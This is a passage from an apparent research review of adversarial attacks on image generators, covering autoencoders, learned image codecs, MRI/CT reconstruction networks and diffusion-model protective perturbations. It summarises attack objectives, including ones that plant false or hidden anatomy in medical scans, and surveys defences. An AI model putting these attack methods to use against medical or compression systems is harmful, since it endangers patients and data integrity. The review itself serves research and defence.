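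Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from images, and attacks on them commonly raise the training loss, which measures the model's error at this task. *CAT* (2025) reports that the protective tool Glaze targets the latent encoder, while another, Mist, combines the latent and training losses. The training loss varies with the noise drawn at each step, so gradients from different draws may point in different directions. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that attacking this loss directly changed the outputs little, apart from slight noise in one background.

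A judge comes closest to what the attacker wants. Kos and colleagues define success with an oracle, as in the broad definition for classifiers:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to O(G(x + δ)) = t,

where O names what the output shows and t is now a class, such as "zero". In practice, they trained a classifier on the latent representations and attacked that. It gave the target label to every altered digit, yet many of the reconstructions didn't show the target. The classifier was easier to fool than the generative model.

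They therefore measured success by feeding each reconstruction back through the model and classifying it on this second pass, which made the classifier considerably more accurate. They also suggest that an attacker who needs only one good example can look through the results and pick one. They used only the latent and output-based attacks on faces, because faces have no natural classes.

### What the definition leaves out

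Some generators take no external input and turn a random code into an image, such as a face that belongs to nobody. An attacker has no original image x to alter, so there is no adversarial perturbation in the sense used here. Lu and Chen extend the idea by perturbing the code itself, whether the model drew it at random or made it from an image. This attack is realistic if one device sends the code to another, because someone could alter it in transit. But people never see the code, so the perturbation budget has to be justified by something other than imperceptibility.

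Other attacks alter an image but fit the formulas poorly. For example, an attacker may try to make a compressor produce a larger file, regardless of how the picture looks afterwards. Chen and Ma observed larger files as a side effect of attacking image quality. The files grew by 4% to 18% for 12 of the 13 versions and by 113% for the other.

Some protective perturbations take effect when someone trains a model on the protected images. The perturbation then changes the model's weights as well as its input, so G depends on δ, and the attack is closer to poisoning than to evasion. The attacker also has to predict how training will go, which isn't necessary when the model is already trained.

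## Attacks on autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a much smaller code. Its encoder turns an image into the code, or latent representation, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Kos and colleagues used a code of 50 numbers for handwritten digits of 784 pixels. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a code drawn at random from the distribution they define. Training also keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so a VAE can generate a new image by decoding a random draw from that curve.

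Kos et al. and Tabacof et al. attacked these models at about the same time, and neither team knew of an earlier attack on this kind of generative model.

### A picture that changes on the way

Kos and colleagues imagine two people who share an autoencoder to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the code, which the receiver decodes. The attacker has a copy of the autoencoder but cannot tamper with the transmitted data, and so puts an altered photograph of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the photograph and transmits its code, but the receiver decodes it into a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

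The same thing could happen with stored images. A surveillance system that compresses its video before analysing it could end up analysing footage of the attacker's choosing. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, give the example of a contract that turns into a different contract in transmission. A sender who decodes the picture and looks at it before sending would notice the switch.

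### Three attacks with one objective

All three attacks by Kos and colleagues minimise

λ‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ),

where λ sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They differ in the loss:

- The classifier attack trains a small classifier to read the digit from the code. The loss is the cross-entropy for the target digit, as in an ordinary attack on a classifier.
- The output attack uses the autoencoder's own training loss, but compares the output with the reconstruction of a target image instead of with the input.
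- The latent attack uses the L2 distance between the altered image's code and a target code. The target can be the code of one image or the average code of many.

The table gives the time each attack took on 1,000 images and the root mean square change per value. All attacks used the same number of steps. SVHN is a set of small colour photographs of street numbers.

| Attack | MNIST, seconds | MNIST, change | SVHN, seconds | SVHN, change |
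| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 277 | 0.120 | 274 | 0.032 |
| Output | 734 | 0.131 | 895 | 0.043 |
| Latent | 236 | 0.105 | 242 | 0.051 |

The main target was a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the VAE's reconstructions from real images. This makes the reconstructions sharper.

### Results on digits, street numbers and faces

On MNIST, the classifier attack fooled the added classifier every time for eight of the ten target digits, but it was much less reliable at making the reconstruction show the target digit. When the target was 4, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4 after a second pass through the autoencoder, and most looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues explain that the classifier sometimes gives a confident label to a code unlike any in the training data, and the decoder cannot turn such a code into a plausible digit.

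The latent attack did much better. When the target was the average code for 0, at least 96% of the images of every other digit came out as zeros. Other targets were harder. For example, only 11% of zeros turned into ones. The output attack did about as well as the latent attack on MNIST.

The automatic score can be wrong. When the latent attack targeted one particular 8, the classifier recognised none of the reconstructions as an 8. Every digit except 0 changed class, as would happen if the classifier read that 8 as a 0.

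Judged by eye, about 85 of 100 latent attacks on images of street numbers produced convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 output attacks. The classifier labeled fewer of the latent attack's results as zeros, between 48% and 71% depending on the original digit. The latent attack also made somewhat larger changes, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between the two attacks. Kos and colleagues found no value of λ that made the classifier attack work on these images.

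On photographs of faces, the ranking was reversed, and the output attack matched the target better with a slightly smaller change. So neither method is best for every model and dataset.

### Why the untargeted latent attack failed

In a targeted latent attack, the loss cannot fall below zero. Once the latent code matches the target, the search can improve only by shrinking the perturbation. The untargeted attack described earlier usually failed because its loss has no lower bound.

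Adjusting λ may not help. Suppose a simple encoder's code moves three units for every unit of change in the image. With λ = 1, each extra unit of change adds 1 to the penalty and reduces the loss by 3, so the search continues until the pixels reach black or white. With λ above 3, the best choice is no change. No value of λ gives a small but effective perturbation, whereas a fixed budget does.

### Inputs that already resembled the target

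Kos and colleagues show the latent attack on 12 street numbers, 11 of which the decoder reconstructed as the target digit, 0. Two of the 12 altered inputs already looked like zeros before decoding. Two more could be read as either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether the viewer looked at the light or the dark areas. If the altered input looks like a zero, reconstructing it as a zero is correct, and the sender might notice the change.

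The perturbations were large compared with those in attacks on classifiers. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a root mean square change of at most 0.031, while the latent attack averaged 0.051 on street numbers and 0.105 on MNIST. Size alone does not explain the effect, because random noise of similar size did not noticeably change the reconstructions of MNIST digits.

### The trade-off between input and output

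Tabacof and colleagues also attacked the latent representation. For VAEs they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, because a VAE encodes an image as a distribution. For each of 25 pairs of original and target images, they tried 100 weights on the size of the change.

Perturbations as small as those that fool classifiers barely changed the reconstructions, and bringing the reconstructions close to the target required heavily distorting the input. Choosing the weight by hand produced some compromises in which the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders.

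When attacking the output, Tabacof and colleagues only managed to blur it, while Kos and colleagues call what seems to be a similar attack very successful. But the result Kos and colleagues got on street numbers, 5 zeros in 100, is closer to what Tabacof and colleagues found.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues score the trade-off by plotting the output's distance from the target against the size of the input change, scaling both axes to run from 0 to 1, and measuring the area under the curve. A larger area means a more resistant model. A model that copied every image perfectly would score 0.5, because each step towards the target in the input would move the output by the same amount.

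Two of the models were versions of DRAW, a VAE that builds a picture over several steps. One had an attention mechanism, which lets it work on a small part of the picture at a time.

| Model | Area, latent attack | Area, output attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple VAE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

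Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues attribute DRAW's greater resistance to its repeated steps and attention. But a real attacker would choose the more effective attack, and DRAW without attention is no harder to fool than a simple VAE under the output attack. The score of 0.95 also seems to reflect a failed search more than a robust model, since submitting the target image itself would bring the output to the target. No attack in the study reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

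### Robustness that came from weak attacks

Later work supports the suspicion that some autoencoders only looked robust. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, trace this apparent robustness to layers that almost erase changes in certain directions. Gradients shrink towards zero as they pass back through these layers, so the attack stalls.

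Their method, GRILL, maximises a product:

D_out · (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ).

D_out is the distance between the attacked and clean outputs, and each of the other terms is the same distance measured at a layer inside the network. By the product rule, the gradient has two parts, one from the output and one from the inner layers. If the output part vanishes, the inner-layer part, scaled by D_out, still gives the attack a direction.

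The team looked for a single perturbation that would damage many images at once. On NVAE, a VAE with many such layers, GRILL increased the output distortion by 38% to 57% over the strongest earlier attack tested. This comparison left out attacks on the output because decoding is slow, so the gain over the best earlier attack may be smaller. On two of the three models with milder versions of the problem, GRILL did about as well as earlier attacks.

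The researchers also tested a defence that moves each code towards more probable values before decoding. It reduced the damage from every attack, but GRILL still did up to 102% more damage to NVAE than the best earlier attack. Testing the defence only against older attacks would have made it look much stronger than it is.

### Building more robust VAEs

One approach limits how much the network can magnify a change. If the encoder can magnify any change by at most K₁ and the decoder by at most K₂, then, leaving the random draw aside,

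‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖₂ ≤ K₁K₂‖δ‖₂.

With both limits at 2, a perturbation of size 0.25 can move the output by at most 1. Barrett and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for VAEs, and their method lets a developer choose the level of robustness before training. Limits that are too strict make reconstructions less accurate. If K₁K₂ were 0.5, any two reconstructions would be at most half as far apart as the original images, so the model would lose much of the difference between them.

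The random draw also limits the damage from a small shift in the code, because a decoder trained on noisy codes has to give similar outputs for nearby codes. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports that adding more noise to the code or the training images lowered the magnification of both the encoder and the decoder and made VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 more robust.

This applies to attacks on the input. When Lu and Chen perturbed the code itself, autoencoders without the random draw were more robust than VAEs. They also found signs that VAEs become less robust when training pushes each number in the code to control a separate feature of the image. Adversarial training on perturbed codes improved robustness.

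Another defence is to replace each part of the code with the nearest entry in a fixed list, which can erase a small shift. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) tested this on radio signals that a classifier had to identify after reconstruction. Accuracy stayed above 95% under FGSM and PGD for small and medium perturbations, whereas with an ordinary VAE it fell to 84% and 54% at ε = 0.1. Choosing the nearest entry also hides the gradient, so the defence needs testing with attacks designed to get around that step.

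### The same attack on image compression

The model in the kitten scenario most closely resembles today's learned image codecs, which are autoencoders that round their code and pack it into a file. It is realistic to assume that an attacker has full access to such a model, because a compression standard has to be public.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, made such codecs decode a 768-by-512-pixel photograph as a different one chosen by the attacker. Earlier work had managed this only with 28-by-28-pixel images of digits. Ordinary PGD fails at the larger size because a good codec returns nearly what it receives. If a pixel is 0.2 in the original and 0.9 in the target, PGD with a budget of 0.08 raises it to 0.28, and the codec returns about 0.28, so the decoded image is the original with a faint trace of the target.

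To produce 0.9, the codec must amplify a change of 0.08 to 0.7, which happens only in narrow regions of the input space. Large steps help the attack find such a region but also tend to carry it back out, so Liang and colleagues repeatedly start with large steps and then shrink them.

In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) searched for different-looking images that compress to the same file. A digital signature on that file would be valid for both images. Their latent attack changed only some of the pixels, because changing all of them turned one image into the other. It succeeded every time against two simple codecs at the three lowest quality settings, and never at the fifth setting or above. It never succeeded against JPEG. The altered images were visibly noisy because the attack did not limit the size of the change.

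Running part of the codec at lower numerical precision stopped every collision in the tests. Madden and colleagues used the same attack as before, so one designed for the lower precision might still work.

The newest defence uses the fact that a codec should output its own input. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (Liang, Pun and Lin, 2026) adjusts each image before compression to reduce the codec's error on that image. An attack needs hundreds of steps to do serious damage, but one or two of these adjustment steps undo most of it.

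They also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Under PGD with a budget of 16/255, one step of refinement raised the average PSNR from 9.9 dB to about 25 dB. This is a large improvement, but an image at 25 dB is still less accurate than one with every value off by 8/255. The average file size under attack fell from 18.0 to just under 12 bits per pixel. The defended codecs still compressed attacked images poorly, since an uncompressed colour image takes only 24 bits per pixel.

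Some attackers make the reconstruction worse to fool certain detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors run a picture through an autoencoder and treat a small reconstruction error as a sign that the picture is fake. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) shows that imperceptible changes can increase that error, so that the detectors take fake images for real ones. Images altered to fool one detector also fooled others, because all of these detectors rely on the same error.

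## Medical image reconstruction

A medical scanner usually records only part of the information for an image, unlike an image codec, which receives the whole picture and discards part of it. A complete scan would take too long or, with X-rays, expose the patient to more radiation. A network then has to fill in what the scanner did not record.

Researchers call this an inverse problem and write it as

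y = Φx + e.

Here x is the true image, Φ describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements, e is noise, and y is what the scanner records. y has fewer values than x. In computed tomography (CT), the measurements are X-ray projections from different directions. In MRI, each measurement is a complex number that gives the strength and position of one wave pattern across the image. The full set of these numbers is called k-space. Broad waves carry overall shapes, and narrow waves carry fine detail. At 8× acceleration, the scanner records about an eighth of k-space.

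With so few measurements, many different images can fit the data even if there is no noise, as *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains. A reconstruction method therefore needs an assumption about what images look like. Classical methods use a simple one and choose the image x that minimises

½‖y − Φx‖₂² + λR(x).

The first term measures how badly x fits the measurements, and R(x) penalises implausible images. Total variation, a common choice for R, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours images made of smooth patches. Other methods favour images that a few wavelets (small, localised wave patterns) can describe.

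A network instead learns from earlier scans what images look like, and its results are usually sharper. The U-Net, a standard image-to-image network, cleans up a "zero-filled" image, made by setting the missing measurements to zero. The end-to-end variational network, or VarNet, alternates between cleaning up the image and adjusting it to better match the measurements. Much of the research on attacks uses these two networks and fastMRI, a public collection of knee and brain scans.

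### Detail that the scanner barely records

A scanner that records only the sum of an image's two pixels gives the same measurement, 1, for the images (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2). Adding their difference, (0.3, −0.3), to an image therefore does not change the measurement. The set of all changes with this property is the kernel of the measurement map Φ. If most training images had a bright first pixel, a network might return (0.8, 0.2) whenever the measurement is 1. For a patient whose true image is (0.5, 0.5), the contrast between the two pixels would be false, even though the reconstruction fits the measurement perfectly. A false detail that looks realistic is called a hallucination, and Buğday and colleagues also use the term for the removal of a real detail.

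If the scanner also records one hundredth of the difference between the pixels, the two images give the measurements (1, 0) and (1, 0.006). An exact reconstruction has to magnify the second measurement, turning a change of 0.006 into an L2 change of 0.42 in the image. An attacker who adds 0.006 to the first patient's second measurement makes the data identical to the second patient's. Any method that reconstructs the second patient's image correctly will then produce the wrong image for the first patient.

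In a 2020 competition on fastMRI data, the best networks sometimes missed small abnormalities at 8× acceleration. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Cheng and colleagues showing that in many such cases the measurements still contained the missing information, but the network failed to use it.

### An untargeted attack on the injured part of the knee

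Morshuis and colleagues looked for noise that would do the most damage to the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. An MRI scanner has several receiver coils, each with its own set of measurements. With yᵢ for the data from coil i and δᵢ for the change to it, the attack is

maximise ‖S ⊙ (G(y + δ) − r)‖₂ subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε‖yᵢ‖₂ for every coil.

G is the network, and the reference r is the image computed from the full set of measurements. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. S is 1 inside a box an annotator drew around an injury and 0 elsewhere, so only damage inside the box counts. The attack used ten steps of PGD, with ε up to 2.5%.

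As ε grew, the U-Net and the VarNet lost structural similarity (SSIM) at about the same rate, although the VarNet gave better images throughout. The similar rate surprised the researchers, because the VarNet repeatedly checks its image against the measurements. But an attacker who has altered the measurements can exploit that check, and the check does not constrain detail the scanner never recorded.

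A senior radiologist helped interpret individual images. One patient had a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. At 8× acceleration and a noise level of 2%, the attacked U-Net image showed a thickened ligament that a doctor could take for an acute injury, while the attacked VarNet image suggested an old tear. When the researchers added the same noise to the full set of measurements, the image barely changed. In another patient, the attack made a ruptured ligament look more uniform, which could hide the rupture. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often doctors would misdiagnose patients.

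Attacks that targeted the box changed the injured region much more than attacks on the whole image, the usual method at the time. An attack that maximises total error need not concentrate on a ligament if it can increase the error more elsewhere.

The team also simulated patients lying at slightly different angles. They rotated each scan by up to 5 degrees in steps of 0.1, reconstructed it, rotated the result back, and kept the angle that gave the worst result. The rotations did less damage than the noise, as expected of an attack that can vary only one number. But at −4.9 degrees the U-Net blurred a sprained ligament enough that it might pass for a torn one, while the same rotation had almost no effect on an image made from all the measurements. A range of angles substantially reduced SSIM for that patient. Because patients do lie at slightly different angles, this is better evidence of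 a practical risk than noise that an optimiser had to find.

Both networks were smaller than the originals because the team lacked the computing power for the full versions. The VarNet had 8 rounds of refinement instead of 12, and both networks had half as many channels. Morshuis and colleagues expected the results to hold for the full-size networks but left testing this to later work.

### A targeted attack that draws a line

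In February 2026, Buğday and colleagues published an attack with a specific false detail as its goal. They took the network's clean reconstruction G(y) and drew a short white line in the centre, which gave a target image t. A mask m is 1 in the region of the line and 0 elsewhere. The attack then minimises

‖m ⊙ (G(y + δ) − t)‖₂² / ‖m‖₁ + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (G(y + δ) − G(y))‖₂² / ‖1 − m‖₁

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

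The first term is the mean squared error inside the mask, where the output should match the line. The second is the mean squared error outside it, where the output should match the clean reconstruction. Dividing by the numbers of pixels in the two regions, ‖m‖₁ and ‖1 − m‖₁, gives the regions equal weight despite their very different sizes.

In the earlier example, where a 50-pixel line is off by 0.5 in a 320 by 320 image, the first term is 0.25 before the attack and the second is 0. The missing line would add only 0.00012 to an ordinary mean squared error over the whole image, so an optimiser could easily leave it missing. With the mask, each pixel in the line counts as much as 2,047 pixels outside it.

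The attack computes both parts of its goal from the network's own output, so it needs no fully sampled scan as a reference. The search is a form of PGD, with 150 steps of size 10⁻⁷ and a budget of 10⁻⁶. The researchers kept the best perturbation from any step. They altered only the real parts of the complex measurements, which was enough.

The attacks targeted pretrained networks on three sets of fastMRI scans. The table shows the average similarity between the clean and attacked versions of both the zero-filled inputs and the reconstructions. NRMSE is the root mean squared error divided by a measure of the image's overall brightness, and lower values mean greater similarity.

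| Network and scans | Input PSNR | Output PSNR | Output NRMSE | Output SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 0.10 | 0.98 |

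The average input PSNR was above 50 dB in every row, far higher than the 30 dB of an ordinary image attack at 8/255. Some individual inputs must have fallen below 50 dB, since the knee averages are barely above it and the standard deviation is about 6 dB. The outputs changed much more than the inputs.

However, a lower output score doesn't necessarily mean a more successful attack. The second term of the objective is meant to keep everything outside the line the same, and a false line alone would leave an output PSNR of about 39 dB in the example above. The brain images from the U-Net scored 26 dB, so they had changed far beyond the line. Buğday and colleagues also saw such changes in the images, where some brains gained what looked like extra folds and some knee joints changed shape. The attacker didn't choose this damage, but it may be more dangerous than a white line because it looks like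 anatomy.

### Trying to detect the false line

A hospital that receives an attacked scan has no clean copy to compare it with. Buğday and colleagues therefore tested whether a classical method, total variation, could provide the comparison. They reconstructed each scan with both the network and total variation and measured how well the two images agreed. If agreement had been clearly worse for attacked scans, a simple threshold on agreement could have flagged them.

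The PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM scores of clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely. The only partial exception was SSIM for the U-Net on brain scans, where the overlap was still too large for a reliable test.

This is partly because the two methods already disagree on clean scans. Suppose they normally agree to 30 dB, and the attack adds a false line that would by itself limit agreement to 39.1 dB. Agreement falls only to 29.5 dB, well within the normal variation between patients. A detector that compares the two images region by region might still work. Buğday and colleagues chose not to train a network as a detector, because attackers have repeatedly adapted to such detectors.

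### The budget, the pseudocode and the missing control

The reported results give some idea of the scale of the raw data, and so of how small a budget of one millionth is. The attack's final objective value was almost always 10⁻⁸ or less, which limits the typical error outside the mask to about 10⁻⁴. Yet for brain scans the U-Net's output had an average NRMSE of 0.76. These figures are consistent only if typical pixel values were around 10⁻⁴.

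A millionth would then be about one percent of a typical value. The average input NRMSE was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the scans, which suggests a similar relative size. The perturbations were therefore small, but probably of the same order as those of Morshuis and colleagues, who allowed up to 2.5%.

The same scale weakens the evidence from the objective's tiny final value, which Buğday and colleagues treat as a sign of success. If the pixel values are around 10⁻⁴, an attack that did nothing would also end with an objective of about 10⁻⁸. The final value should be compared with the value before the attack, which the paper does not report. The example images are better evidence that the attack worked.

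At every step, the printed pseudocode also clips the real part of each altered measurement to between 0 and 1. That makes sense for pixels, but the real part of a k-space value can be negative, and clipping −0.0001 to 0 changes it by a hundred times the budget. The high input PSNRs suggest that the final comparison didn't include this step, because deleting all the negative real parts would have badly damaged the zero-filled images. If the search did include it, the researchers optimised each perturbation for different data from the data on which they tested it. The pseudocode may not match the program, so anyone building on the attack should check the released code.

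The most important gap is that neither Buğday and colleagues nor Morshuis and colleagues report a test in which random noise of the same size replaces the optimised perturbation. Buğday and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "can easily arise in practice purely as a result of noise", but without that test, their experiment doesn't show how often a scanner would produce a harmful perturbation by chance. Morshuis and colleagues did measure the thermal noise in their scans and found it similar in size to their perturbations.

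An easy control would be to add random noise of the same L2 size to the same scans many times and count how often a false structure appears. The closest experiment comes from a study whose conclusions about networks were much more favourable.

### Are networks less stable than classical methods?

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* started the dispute. Antun and colleagues tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, and concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable methods. For several of the networks, they found nearly invisible perturbations that caused severe artefacts. Classical methods still produced accurate images from the same altered data.

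They also tested two other kinds of instability. In one test, they added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of these details, while a network called Deep MRI reproduced them well, although its training data contained no such symbols. In the other test, they gave the networks more measurements than in training. Three networks got worse, one stopped improving, and only Deep MRI improved, as a classical method would. Deep MRI was still very sensitive to tiny perturbations, so a network that does well on one test may do poorly on another.

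The comparison with classical methods was flawed because the researchers had computed perturbations only for the networks. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, attacked each method separately. They used ten knee images at 4× acceleration and four methods: a U-Net, a VarNet, a classical wavelet method, and an untrained network fitted to each scan individually. They then tested each perturbation on all four methods.

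All four methods were vulnerable to attacks designed for them. Perturbations computed for the U-Net had only a mild effect on the wavelet method, as Antun and colleagues had found. But perturbations computed for the wavelet method also had only a mild effect on the U-Net. The earlier result therefore showed that the attacks didn't transfer well, not that the wavelet method was stable.

In the plots, the untrained network looked slightly more robust than the U-Net and the wavelet method, and the VarNet slightly less. Darestani and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because the search may have found the worst case for one method and missed it for another. They also found that all the methods lost similar amounts of accuracy on scans from a different source, and that the classical method was worse than the networks at recovering small injuries in real scans.

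In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) found that networks were at least as robust as total variation. They trained more than 25 networks and attacked them with PGD from several random starting points. To attack total variation, they wrote its algorithm as a long sequence of steps and computed a gradient through all of them. They shortened the sequence to make this feasible, which may have weakened the attack. A weaker attack would have made total variation look more robust than it is, so it can't explain why the networks did as well or better.

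Their most realistic test used fastMRI knee images of 102,400 pixels and 17,178 simulated measurements, about a sixth of the full number. Under attack, the networks had smaller errors than total variation, averaged over 30 images. Total variation blurred the fine details. The networks' images stayed sharp and the centre of the knee was largely unaffected, but at high noise levels small vessel-like structures appeared in the surrounding fat. Gaussian noise of the same size didn't impair the networks. The two attack papers lacked this control, and its result doesn't support the idea that random noise easily causes such structures.

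| Study | Networks attacked | Classical method attacked separately? | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antun and colleagues | Six existing networks | No | Networks typically unstable |
| Darestani and colleagues | U-Net, VarNet and one untrained network | Yes, a wavelet method | All vulnerable, no clear ranking |
| Genzel and colleagues | More than 25, trained by the team | Yes, total variation | Networks at least as robust |

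Genzel and colleagues suspect that training explains some of the disagreement. They added random noise to the measurements during training, and when they left it out, one network's error grew dramatically at an adversarial noise level of about 15%. They write that the networks Antun and colleagues tested do not seem to have been trained with noise. But Antun and colleagues say that one of the unstable networks, AUTOMAP, was trained with it. Training with noise probably helps, but it can't fully explain the disagreement.

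Whether the centre of the knee is safe depends on the attacker's goal. Genzel and colleagues maximised the error over the whole image. Morshuis and colleagues targeted the injured region instead and damaged its reconstruction at similar noise levels.

Genzel and colleagues also used transfer to examine what the attacks had done. On artificial images of ellipses, a strong attack on one network, with 8% noise, produced false ellipses. The same false ellipses appeared when they applied total variation reconstruction to the altered measurements. The attack had in effect added the ellipses to the measurements, so the network had not invented them. The detector tested by Buğday and colleagues could miss such an attack because it relies on the classical image being free of the false detail. If the detail is in the measurements, both reconstructions may contain it and agree.

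Classical methods do have mathematical guarantees. For images that suit their assumptions, theory limits the error to

‖reconstruction − x‖₂ ≤ C‖e‖₂

for some constant C. Buğday and colleagues see a contradiction between calling total variation provably robust and finding it vulnerable to attack. The two are compatible. If C is 10, noise of size 0.02 may still cause an error of 0.2, and real scans only partly fit the assumption of smooth patches. The guarantee excludes unlimited damage but can leave room for a harmful artefact.

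Other groups have since found that classical methods can fail too. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction To Small Adversarial Perturbations*, report large instabilities in conventional multi-coil methods. A review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), finds no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical methods. Two of its five authors, Heckel and Chaudhari, also wrote the 2021 comparison, so the review isn't fully independent, but its conclusion is consistent with the experiments that attacked both kinds of method.

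### Accuracy against stability

The two-pixel example suggests that the problem lies partly in Φ, whatever method one uses. *The Troublesome Kernel* (2025), by Nina Gottschling, Vegard Antun and two colleagues, develops this idea into theorems that apply to every reconstruction method, including classical ones.

A short calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose two images differ by v, and a method G reconstructs both with an error of at most a. Then the two outputs must differ by at least

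‖v‖₂ − 2a,

while the measurements differ by only ‖Φv‖₂. In the two-pixel example, ‖v‖₂ is 0.42 and ‖Φv‖₂ is 0.006. With a = 0.05, the outputs differ by at least 0.32, so the method magnifies this change in the data more than 50 times. A method that magnifies it less must be less accurate on at least one of the images.

A method that ignores all changes below 0.01 is stable, but it can't tell the two patients apart. If it returns (0.8, 0.2) for both, it gives one patient a detail that belongs to the other. If it returns the average, (0.65, 0.35), it invents less detail, but both images are slightly wrong, much as total variation blurs fine structures. One of the theorems shows that a method that does too well on a single image can wrongly transfer details from that image to another. Others show that the best balance between accuracy and stability is generally difficult to find, and that standard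 training may encourage hallucinations.

*The Troublesome Kernel* also states that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, "are not rare events". Buğday and colleagues explain this as a probability greater than zero. On its own, that is a weak claim, since a failure in one scan in a billion would satisfy it. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers describe the results more strongly, writing that hallucinations occur "with high probability" when a method is too accurate on particular data. Neither description gives a rate for a particular scanner and network.

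The follow-up, *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to scanners whose measurements are not a linear function of the image. The researchers also try to make the limits computable. For a given measurement, they consider the set of all realistic images that could have produced it, allowing for noise. The diameter of this set is the greatest distance between two images in it. If the diameter is 0.42, any single output must be wrong by at least 0.21 for at least one of the possible images, because it can't be closer than half the diameter to both of the images that are farthest apart.

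The largest such diameter over all measurements also limits the size of the false details a method can transfer, if it returns only realistic images that fit the measurements. But a method that is too stable will transfer some small details.

Iagaru and colleagues developed algorithms that estimate this limit without a true image of the patient, and tested them on MRI, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. The estimate depends on which images count as realistic. In most of their experiments, these were a finite set of examples, so the limit could be too optimistic if the set didn't include a rare disease.

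Defences can still remove instability that comes from the network rather than from Φ, but they cannot recover a detail that left no trace in the measurements. The 2024 review describes networks with built-in limits on how they respond to changes, including a version that avoids a loss of accuracy by applying the limit only near realistic images. *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* leaves the network unchanged and adjusts suspicious measurements within a small neighbourhood until they pass a consistency check. The paper reports that this method also works against attackers who know about it.

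### Artefacts without an attacker

An MRI scanner is normally a closed system, and Darestani and colleagues note that it usually has no adversary. They study the worst case because faulty coils, magnet drift and patient movement also disturb the measurements. Learning how often such disturbances mislead doctors requires looking at ordinary scans.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. In two patients, some artefacts resembled disease, but other images from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions.

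Another clinical study, *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, is more reassuring. Its raters showed no significant preference between deep-learning and conventional images when judging artefacts, and the researchers saw no clear case in which the faster method hid a disease. However, they found vertical bands specific to the deep-learning images, and some doctors at their hospital prefer to combine both kinds of scan.

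The 84.8% is not a hallucination rate, because an artefact can be a stripe that no radiologist would mistake for anatomy, and a sharper image can also make an old artefact easier to see. However, according to *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review of clinical studies, the risk of hallucination grows with acceleration because fewer measurements leave more possible images that fit the data.

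## Diffusion models and protective perturbations

A protective perturbation is one that a picture's owner adds to disrupt image generators that someone else might use to edit or imitate the picture. Ruiz and colleagues used such perturbations against face-editing networks in 2020. Most later work concerns diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download its weights.

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, call this immunising a picture. They aim to make faking a picture with AI harder, but accept that immunising cannot prevent all fakes, since a skilled person can still make one in Photoshop.

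### How a latent diffusion model works

A latent diffusion model combines an autoencoder with a network that predicts noise. Training mixes the latent code z of an image x with Gaussian noise ε:

zₜ = √aₜ · z + √(1 − aₜ) · ε.

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so at late steps the mixture is almost pure noise. The network receives zₜ, the step number and a text prompt c, and has to predict ε. The training loss is the average squared error over many steps and draws of noise:

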